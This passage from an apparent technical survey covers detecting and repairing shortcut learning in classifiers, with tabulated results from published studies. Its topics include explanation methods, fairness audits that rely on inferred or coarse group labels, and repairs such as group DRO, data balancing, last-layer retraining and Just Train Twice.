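Searches based on heat maps assume that a person will recognize a shortcut in an explanation of the classifier's behavior. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with shortcuts they had planted. In two sets of X-rays and a set of dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one category. They counted a network as relying on the artifact if adding it to images from other categories changed the network's answer to the category trained with it more than 85% of the time. They compared these networks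 with normal ones that changed their answers less than 10% of the time.

They tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-supplied concept. Heat maps generally highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the network did not. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, the average scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal networks. All the heat map methods performed poorly on the blur.

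In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
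|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the classifier that relied on a shortcut. When warned, only the participants who used TCAV rejected it. But TCAV doesn't help find unknown shortcuts, because someone has to think of the concept first.

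Heat maps and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop a bad classifier from being used. Among participants who received no warning, the median rating for the shortcut classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people notice. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to identify, from a single explanation, whether a network relied on the artifact. On images of simple shapes, this classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time on explanations from new networks, compared with 50% for guessing. People often could not see the cues it used.

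This does not solve the auditor's problem. The classifier learned from dozens of networks known to rely on the same artifact, and an auditor searching for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The two studies are compatible because explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people don't recognize unless they already suspect it.

### Which searches still need group labels

Some methods described as discovery require the auditor to name and label an attribute first. OSCAR and the 2026 method by Achara and colleagues both need those labels to train the attribute network and to balance the reference network's data. They discover only where in the image the attribute's influence may lie.

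| Method | Group labels needed to search | Output | Work left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | No | Unnamed clusters | Work out what the cases share |
| Domino | No | Clusters with suggested descriptions | Check the descriptions |
| SpRAy | No | Clusters of heat maps | Recognize a shortcut in the maps |
| OSCAR | Yes | One map of regions linked to the attribute | Choose the attribute, interpret the map |
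| Achara and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Several recurring maps | Choose the attribute, interpret the maps |
| ShortcutProbe | No | Unnamed directions | Work out what the directions represent |
| UNMASK | No | Named patterns, tested on the classifier | Decide which patterns are legitimate evidence |

Achara and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of method. An auditor could use clustering to find candidate attributes, label them, and then map each one.

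### Confirming a candidate

The auditor first has to turn a candidate group into an attribute that people can label consistently, such as "a tube entering the chest" rather than "looks treated." Someone who doesn't know which images came from the candidate group should then label a mixed sample. For the pneumothorax clusters, 50 images from each would have been plenty, because the difference in how often drains appeared was about 67 points and a sample of that size has a margin of about ±15 points.

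If the attribute does distinguish the candidate group, the auditor needs labels for a larger test set. A trained detector can reduce the work of labeling. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched the written reports on X-rays from a different hospital for terms such as "chest tube", trained a network to detect chest drains from those labels, and ran it on the NIH images. Using the resulting labels, the paper closely reproduced the finding of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

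The larger test set should consist of cases that were not used in the search. The worst of many clusters will look bad partly by chance, as the section on measuring errors explained. This bias is greater if the search used the errors to form the clusters. On fresh cases, the auditor can calculate error rates by attribute and correct label without it.

A gap on fresh data still does not prove that the classifier relies on drains. Collapsed lungs without drains may be smaller and harder to see, which would lower the AUROC even for a network that ignored drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence by comparing the classifier's scores for images with and without drains, after a search had suggested them as a shortcut. Scores were higher with a drain for both sexes and in both datasets, even among patients without a pneumothorax. Balancing the test images for drains also removed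 the classifier's gap between men and women (see the section on measuring errors).

Even then, a patient with a drain but no recorded pneumothorax may have had one recently, and some trace of it may remain on the X-ray. To rule out that the classifier is responding to this trace rather than to the drain, an auditor can erase the drain from the image and submit it again.

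## What missing, inferred or coarse labels hide

To confirm a suspected shortcut, auditors need group labels for at least a sample of cases. Many have no labels, only inferred labels, or categories too broad to show where the classifier fails. Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these problems can hide. In this section, a group is all the cases that share an attribute value or a combination of values.

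### Accuracy without labels

Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and 200 of those cases belong to a group that nobody has labeled. If all 100 errors fall in the group, its accuracy is 50%. If none do, its accuracy is 100%. For overall accuracy a and a group that makes up a share π of the cases, the limits are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a+\pi-1}{\pi}\right) \le \text{accuracy}_g \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{\pi}\right)$$

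A larger test set does not narrow this range of possible group accuracies, because the uncertainty does not come from sampling. The range widens as the group shrinks. At 90% overall accuracy, a group that makes up a tenth of the cases could have 0% accuracy. To be sure that every group making up 20% of the cases has at least 80% accuracy, an auditor would need overall accuracy of at least 96%.

### Inferred labels that shrink a gap

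Now suppose the true accuracies are 90% in group A and 80% in group B, and the auditor infers who belongs to which. Of the people labeled A, 95% really belong to A. Of those labeled B, 70% really belong to B. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the auditor measures

$$0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 80 = 89.5\% \qquad 0.70 \times 80 + 0.30 \times 90 = 83\%$$

The measured gap is 6.5 points instead of 10 because each inferred group contains some members of the other. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by p_A + p_B − 1, where p_A and p_B are the shares of inferred groups A and B that are labeled correctly. Here that factor is 0.65. An auditor who knows these shares can divide the measured gap by the factor to recover the 10 points, but only if the two kinds of error are unrelated.

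### Inferred labels that exaggerate a gap

Race inferred from an address usually violates that condition, because neighborhoods differ in income as well as race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary neighborhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B.

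An auditor who gives each applicant the most likely label will label everyone in the rich neighborhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The measured approval gap is then 100 points instead of 40, because the auditor has counted the approved members of B as A and the rejected members of A as B. If the labeling errors had been unrelated to the decisions, the same error rate would have shrunk the measured gap to 16 points.

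Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead, so that someone from the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. The table compares the two methods under three lending policies. The first two policies come from their paper, and the third reverses the favoritism in the second.

| Approval rates for A and B | True gap | Gap with most likely label | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
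| Rich: 100% and 100%; poor: 0% and 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich: 70% and 80%; poor: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich: 80% and 70%; poor: 30% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting gives the exact gap when neighbors from different groups have the same approval rate. It overstates the gap if group B is approved more often than its A neighbors and understates it if B is approved less often. Reporting both estimates doesn't guarantee that the true gap lies between them, since both are too high in the second row.

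Real mortgage data resemble the third row. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded self-reported race, then estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement grew as the researchers required more certainty before assigning a race. At a cutoff of 90%, they could not classify 63% of applicants, and the Black and Hispanic applicants they could classify lived in highly segregated tracts with low approval rates. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, assigning a single race could overstate or understate the gap.

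The CFPB used race inferred from surname and address (the BISG method described earlier) in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it tends to, but they do not show how large the true gap at Ally was.

One improvement is to infer race from everything the classifier receives. People with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race, so weighting decisions by the inferred probabilities of race gives the right approval rates. Estimated error rates can still be wrong because they also depend on the true outcome, and people of different races with identical inputs may repay at different rates.

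### Bounds from inferred labels

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that inferred labels generally cannot determine a group gap, even with unlimited data. For example, an auditor who uses neighborhood as a proxy for group membership knows how often the classifier is right in each neighborhood and what share of residents belong to the group, but not how often it is right for group members there. The auditor can calculate a single value for the gap only if the proxy perfectly predicts group membership or the outcomes, or if the auditor assumes that group membership and outcomes are unrelated among people with the same proxy value.

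Without such an assumption, the auditor can apply the limits from the start of this section inside each neighborhood z and add up the results:

$$\max(0,\ a_z + \pi_z - 1) \le P(\text{correct and in the group} \mid z) \le \min(a_z,\ \pi_z)$$

Kallus and colleagues show that, for two groups, this gives the narrowest range the data allow. To see how much depends on the proxy in the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the classifier is right for 160 of 200 people in one neighborhood and 740 of 800 in another, and the group still has 200 members.

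| Group members in each neighborhood | Possible accuracy in the group | Possible accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 50 | 55% to 100% | 88% to 99% |
| 190 and 10 | 75% to 85% | 91% to 94% |

The auditor learns almost nothing from the weaker proxy, because the group's accuracy could even be higher than everyone else's. The auditor can use the stronger proxy to prove that the group's accuracy is at least 6 points lower.

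In two case studies, Kallus and colleagues used proxies for race to calculate the range of possible disparities. For mortgages, the proxies were county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates but also zero, so the data could not establish a disparity in either direction. The other study examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using as proxies genetic variants that help determine the dose and are strongly related to race. These were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

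An auditor with inferred labels should report a range along with any single estimate. Even if the range is too wide to be useful otherwise, it prevents a lender from presenting a small estimated gap as proof of equal treatment.

### Coarse labels and intersections

Correct labels can also hide a failure if they are too broad. In this hypothetical audit, the classifier is 90% accurate for men, for women, for White people and for Black people:

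| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 480 of 500 (96%) | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) |
| Women | 570 of 600 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 630 of 700 (90%) |
| Total | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 1,980 of 2,200 (90%) |

The classifier is wrong for 40% of Black women, but they are too few to lower the average accuracy for women or for Black people when accuracy for the other combinations of sex and race is slightly above 90%. An auditor who received separate results for sex and race could not discover this, because cross-tabulating requires both labels for the same person.

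*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, even though race and sex together fully determine each person's result. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods of making classifiers fairer often equalize results for each trait separately but leave substantial fairness violations for combinations of traits.

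Broad categories within a single trait cause the same problem. If a classifier is 90% accurate for patients recorded as "Asian", and a fifth of those patients are of Vietnamese descent, its accuracy for the Vietnamese patients could again be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

### Why data alone cannot identify a shortcut

The methods in the previous section search for shortcuts without group labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no such method can work in general from inputs and correct labels alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features. In the data, the first agrees with the correct label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time, and whether one agrees is unrelated to whether the other does. Two different worlds could have produced these data:

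| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Real evidence: agrees 75% of the time everywhere | Spurious: agrees 80% of the time in half of the data, 90% in the other half |
| World 2 | Spurious: agrees 80% of the time in half of the data, 70% in the other half | Real evidence: agrees 85% of the time everywhere |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A method without added information receives only inputs and labels, with no record of which half a case came from.
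2. Once the halves are mixed, both worlds produce every combination of features and label equally often. Both features are right in 63.75% of cases, for example, and both are wrong in 3.75%.
3. A method that receives the same data must treat them in the same way, whichever world they came from.
4. The correct answer differs, because a classifier should ignore the second feature in World 1 and the first in World 2.
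5. Every method therefore gets the wrong answer in at least one of the worlds.

More data would not help, since the two worlds produce exactly the same data. Lin and colleagues show more generally that whenever a spurious feature is related to the label, the same data could have come from another process in which that feature is real evidence.

They also tested the argument on images of handwritten digits in two colors. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the real evidence and the color was spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. In the test images, the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time. The figures are test accuracies:

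| Method | Shape is real | Color is real |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which emphasizes cases that an easily biased network gets wrong | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the halves from a first network's errors | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL seems to have solved the problem if one looks only at the first column. It assumes that whatever an ordinary network learns first is the shortcut. When color was the real evidence, EIIL discarded it and kept the shortcut. (Just Train Twice, a repair method in the next section, makes a similar bet.)

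Such methods may still be useful despite the proof, because networks often learn shortcuts first, as the first section explained. But the methods have to assume that this holds for the data at hand, and the training data cannot confirm it. The search methods in the previous section mostly leave a person to decide whether a feature is a shortcut, such as someone who knows from medicine, not from the X-rays, that a chest drain does not cause a collapsed lung.

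### What added information is enough

Knowing which half each case came from is enough in the example, because the real feature's accuracy stays the same across the halves and the spurious one's changes. Lin and colleagues show that less can also be enough. Their method, ZIN, uses an extra variable Z, such as the date or place of collection, to divide the cases into useful parts. Z must meet two conditions:

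- Among cases with the same real features, no division based on Z reveals anything more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, at least one division based on Z changes how well that feature predicts the label.

If a hospital's pneumonia rate changed between years but the signs of pneumonia in the lungs did not, comparing the years would show that the hospital marker is spurious. A variable that directly causes the label or results from it fails the first condition. Any division of the data calculated from the inputs and labels together also fails it, so EIIL has no such guarantee. Under further assumptions, the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for ZIN, but the proofs cover only selecting features or combining them linearly, not deep networks in general.

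An auditor cannot fully check the first condition from the data alone, because the check requires knowing which features are real, and that requires knowing how the data arose. In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognize smiles and gender was the hidden shortcut. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, 67.3% with ZIN, which used seven other annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", and 75.0% with IRM, which received the gender labels. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which smiling probably makes more visible, so even this experiment may not meet the first condition.

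### Guarding every group above a given size

Another approach is to protect all groups at once without finding out who belongs to them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, ask the developer only for the size of the smallest group worth protecting, as a share α of the cases. Training then minimizes the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the original. They prove that a distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include every group of size α or larger. In practice, the method ignores cases whose loss is below a cutoff η and penalizes the rest by the square of the excess:

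$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\max(0,\ \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) - \eta)\right]^2$$

The drawback is that the worst possible group may be much worse off than any real one. In the example with 90% accuracy, the worst possible fifth of the cases contains all 100 errors and 100 correct cases, so the guaranteed accuracy for a 20% group is again only 50%. The published distance is even more conservative. With α at 0.2, it allows reweightings that contain only errors, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero. If the loss counts only errors, improving the worst fifth is the same as reducing errors overall. The method can improve on ordinary training only because the loss also measures how wrong the predictions are.

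The method helped in a text-prediction experiment with users who copied tweets in African American English or standard American English. For the minority dialect, estimated median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. But mislabeled cases also have high losses, so training may focus on those errors instead of on a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

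### Groups that a program can compute

No imperfect classifier can protect every possible group, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a group, and it fails on all of them. A compromise is to protect every group that a simple program can identify from recorded data.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply this to calibration, which means that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% turn out to be positive. A lender can satisfy this for a whole group by giving every member the group's average score, which hurts the members most likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every group S from a large collection, such as all the groups definable by up to four attributes:

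$$\left|\,P(y = 1 \mid \text{score} = v,\ S) - v\,\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } S \text{ and } v$$

The groups can overlap and need not involve any protected trait. The researchers give an algorithm that repeatedly finds a group with wrong scores and corrects those scores. They show that this correction need not make an existing model's predictions less accurate.

Multicalibration would correct part of the problem in the first section's worked example. Suppose a model gives everyone with the attribute a score of 95%. Of the 700 people who have the attribute but whose real evidence points to "no", only 475 (68%) are positive, so the model would have to lower their scores. It would still use the attribute, because the attribute does predict the label in those data, and the corrected scores would be wrong if that correlation changed after deployment. Multicalibration can therefore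 prevent miscalibrated scores for a group within the available data without removing the shortcut. It also cannot protect a group that can't be identified from the inputs.

Kearns and colleagues study how to audit an existing classifier for unfair treatment of groups defined by combinations of protected traits. The auditor looks for the group with the largest violation, which depends on both the group's size and how far its rate of yes decisions (or its false positive rate) is from the overall rate. With 30 yes-or-no traits, there are over a billion ways to choose which traits define a group. A moderate sample is enough to estimate the rates for all these groups, but checking the groups one by one takes too long.

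"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding a group a classifier treats differently is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a simple rule that predicts slightly better than chance whenever one exists. The two are connected because membership in such a group helps predict the classifier's decisions. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find such a group, even when groups are defined by simple combinations of traits. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for multicalibration.

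The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime in US communities. If a search succeeds, it produces a specific group that anyone can check, but a failed search does not prove that no such group exists. The auditor does not have to list every combination of attributes, but still needs labels for each person's protected attributes.

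### The privacy case against collecting labels

These problems are a reason to collect labels, but people have good reasons to withhold them. A record of someone's race, religion or sexual orientation can leak, or an organization can use it for the discrimination it was meant to detect. Kallus and colleagues note that health insurers lack race data for most members partly because people fear such discrimination. The people who fear it most may be the least likely to share this information, which would also bias the audit.

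Inferring labels instead of collecting them still creates a sensitive record about people who never agreed to provide one, and the record is wrong for many of them. Not knowing a trait does not guarantee fair treatment either. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a lending model in which the same financial record means different things in two groups. A bank that must ignore group membership finds lending too risky and stops, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off. That example is about using group labels to make decisions, whereas an audit can use labels that the classifier never receives.

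Technical protections can reduce the conflict. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) cites work on computing with encrypted labels and on differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals. In one simple version, each person's device reports the true label with 75% probability and the opposite label otherwise, so nobody can be sure of any individual's group. Because the label errors are random, they are unrelated to the classifier's errors, and the correction from earlier in this section works. With two equally large groups, the measured gap is half the true one, so the auditor doubles it. This also doubles the margin of error, so the audit needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

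The privacy objection is strongest against labeling everyone permanently, which few audits need. Testing pairs of résumés that differ only in the name doesn't require knowing anyone's race, and the EU's Article 4a requires organizations to show that other data would not be enough. A voluntary sample of several hundred or a few thousand people per group is often enough to measure error rates for real people, if someone other than the classifier's developers holds the labels. Such a sample can also show whether errors in inferred labels are related to the classifier's errors, which the inferred labels alone cannot show. The auditor can check how typical the volunteers are by comparing their classifier scores with those of people who declined.

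## Repairing the classifier with thresholds, reweighting and retraining

The labeled sample that confirms a failure can also help to repair it, and the right repair depends on the cause. If a classifier ranks cases equally well in every group and only the scores are shifted, a separate decision threshold for each group may be enough. If its predictions rely on a shortcut, engineers usually have to retrain at least part of it. In the discussion of thresholds, a group is all the cases with the same attribute value. In the rest of this section, the cases in a group also have the same correct label.

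### A separate threshold for each group

If one group's scores are shifted, as group B's were in the section on measuring errors, moving that group's threshold can equalize the error rates without retraining. To find the new threshold, an engineer can take a labeled sample of group B's healthy patients and choose the score that the desired share of them exceed. Small samples make this imprecise. If 8 of 50 healthy patients (16%) exceed the threshold, the group's actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

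Setting a separate threshold for each group can cancel a shortcut that shifts all of a group's scores by about the same amount. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a network's scores on Waterbirds are roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Requiring a higher score to classify a bird on water as a waterbird should therefore undo much of the background's effect. But in the first section's worked example, the attribute rule gives everyone with the same attribute value the same score, so no threshold can separate the positives from the negatives among them.

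Separate thresholds require a group label for every future case, not just for a test sample. They can also give two people with the same score different decisions because of their race or sex, which is often illegal. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Regulation B forbids considering race directly, so a separate threshold for Black applicants would probably be illegal even if it corrected a bias against them. Setting a threshold for each scanner or hospital doesn't raise this problem. Doctors also already use age-adjusted cutoffs for some tests, such as the D-dimer test for blood clots.

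The other repairs in this section use group labels, if at all, only while engineers train and choose the classifier. The finished classifier applies one rule to everyone, without needing anyone's group label.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

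Each group's loss is an average over its own members, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

Training only on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q, with all the weights adding up to 1, and change the weights gradually:

1. Measure each group's current loss on a few training cases.
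2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how quickly the weights react.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's settings slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

Here is one round for two groups with equal starting weights and η = 0.5:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
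| exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.105 | 1.822 |
| Weight before × exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.553 | 0.911 |
| Weight after dividing by the sum | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The next network update therefore gives group 2 about 1.65 times as much weight as group 1. If the losses did not change, a second round would move the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the time for each pass through the data.

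### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO can respond only to differences in training loss between groups. If a large network memorizes all its training cases, every group's loss falls to nearly zero, and the group weights stop changing because exp(η × 0) is 1. Such a network minimizes both worst-group and average training loss, even if it has learned a shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularization, which means restricting how closely a network can fit its training data. One form is an L2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss and so discourages large settings. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on Waterbirds. The other form is early stopping, which ends training after a small number of passes through the data. These are the worst-group test accuracies from their 2019 experiments:

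| Regularization | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. It helped on Waterbirds even though the network fitted every training image, so memorization does not always cancel the benefit. Strong regularization made ERM worse in the rare groups but made group DRO much better. A strongly regularized network cannot fit every training case, and the two methods differ in which cases it gets wrong.

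Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. In a Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point for the largest, landbirds on land. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the engineer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

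### Balancing the training data

A simpler repair is to balance the groups and then train as usual. Subsampling discards cases at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the cases but draws from each group equally often during training.

In the first section's worked example, subsampling leaves 250 cases in each of the four groups. The attribute then agrees with the label in only half of the remaining cases, so the attribute rule is 50% accurate. Ordinary training now favors the evidence rule, which is 90% accurate. However, subsampling discards nine-tenths of the data. On CelebA, it would keep only 5,548 of 162,770 training images.

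Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared balancing with group DRO on four datasets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Language inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by correct label only | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
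| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on language inference. The shortcut there is negation words, which appear in about 7% of the training examples. Subsampling would discard 96% of the data to remove a correlation that affects few examples, while group DRO can reweight the data less drastically.

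Group DRO can also reach solutions that training with fixed weights cannot. Suppose one version of a network has a loss of 0.6 in both of two groups, a second has losses of 0 and 1, and a third has losses of 1 and 0. Whatever the weights, the second or third version has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, so reweighted training never selects the first. Group DRO selects the first version because its worst group loss is 0.6 rather than 1. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example and prove that this cannot happen when the loss is convex, as it is for many simple models.

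Subsampling depends less on strong regularization than reweighting and group DRO do. Weights stop mattering once a network memorizes every case, but a discarded case has no influence however long training lasts. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks with weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling by group. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO per pass through the data, so they recommend trying it first.

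### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes a network has already learned the real evidence and its final layer merely gives too much weight to the shortcut. Suppose that a bird feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, that a background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and that the final layer calculates

$$s = 1 \times \text{bird} + 2 \times \text{background}$$

A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting the background's weight to zero raises the score to 1 and corrects the mistake without changing any earlier layer.

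Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, corrects for spurious correlations in minutes. It freezes every layer of the network except the last, then trains a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

Their evidence that networks learn the real features comes from Waterbirds. An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images. The same network reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network whose training images contained no exceptions to the pairing of bird type and background improved from 38.4% to 94%. For comparison, a network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%.

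The real features are not always recoverable. One experiment used images like those in the first section, with a handwritten digit as the shortcut and a car or truck as the harder, real feature. Retraining the last layer recovered the harder feature almost fully when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, but could not fully recover it when the digit matched in all of them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that useful features can also disappear before the last layer, and report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks when they retrain on features from every layer.

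DFR works best with cases that the network did not train on, because the network may have memorized its training cases, leaving no errors for the new last layer to correct. These held-out cases need group labels, or substitutes such as the text patterns that UNMASK finds. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from earlier papers of 92.1% for DFR and 90.7% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 86.9% and 89.3% respectively on CelebA. DFR is therefore a reasonable first choice for someone who has a finished network, a few hundred labeled cases and little computing power.

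### Just Train Twice

If nobody has labeled the training cases, engineers can try to guess which ones contradict the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network for a short time and list the training cases it still gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, with each listed case repeated a fixed number of times, such as 50.

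The method, JTT, depends on the first network learning the shortcut before it has time to memorize the exceptions. Garg and colleagues calculate what its errors should then contain. If the shortcut matches the label in a share ρ of the cases, and the network departs from the shortcut in a share ε of them, the share of errors that are exceptions is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

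With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 5% of the data but about 72% of the errors.

The real list for Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but only about 46% of the images on it were exceptions to the shortcut. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water, which fit it. Liu and colleagues suggest that these appear because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the training images. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

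JTT therefore works partly by balancing the correct labels, which engineers can do without guessing which group each example belongs to. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting by correct label averaged 76.2% over the four datasets, compared with 74.1% for JTT.

Liu and colleagues' own results were more favorable. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. But average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. If a network learns the real evidence first, as in the colored-digit experiment in the previous section, JTT will emphasize the wrong cases.

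### Finding memorized cases by blurring them

JTT has to stop training the first network at the right moment, because a network that has memorized every case has no errors to list. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead measures whether a small change to the image flips the network's answer, a signal that remains after training is complete. The network classifies most cases by a shared rule, so its answers on them should stay the same. It memorizes details of each exception, so the change is more likely to flip its answer there.

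Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether the network's answer changed:

| Group | Training images | Share whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Blurring changed the classifier's answer for 462 images. These included 70.4% of the exceptions, but only 36.6% of the 462 images were exceptions. Kumar then split the images of each kind of bird by whether the answer had changed, and retrained with equal weight on the four guessed groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups instead.

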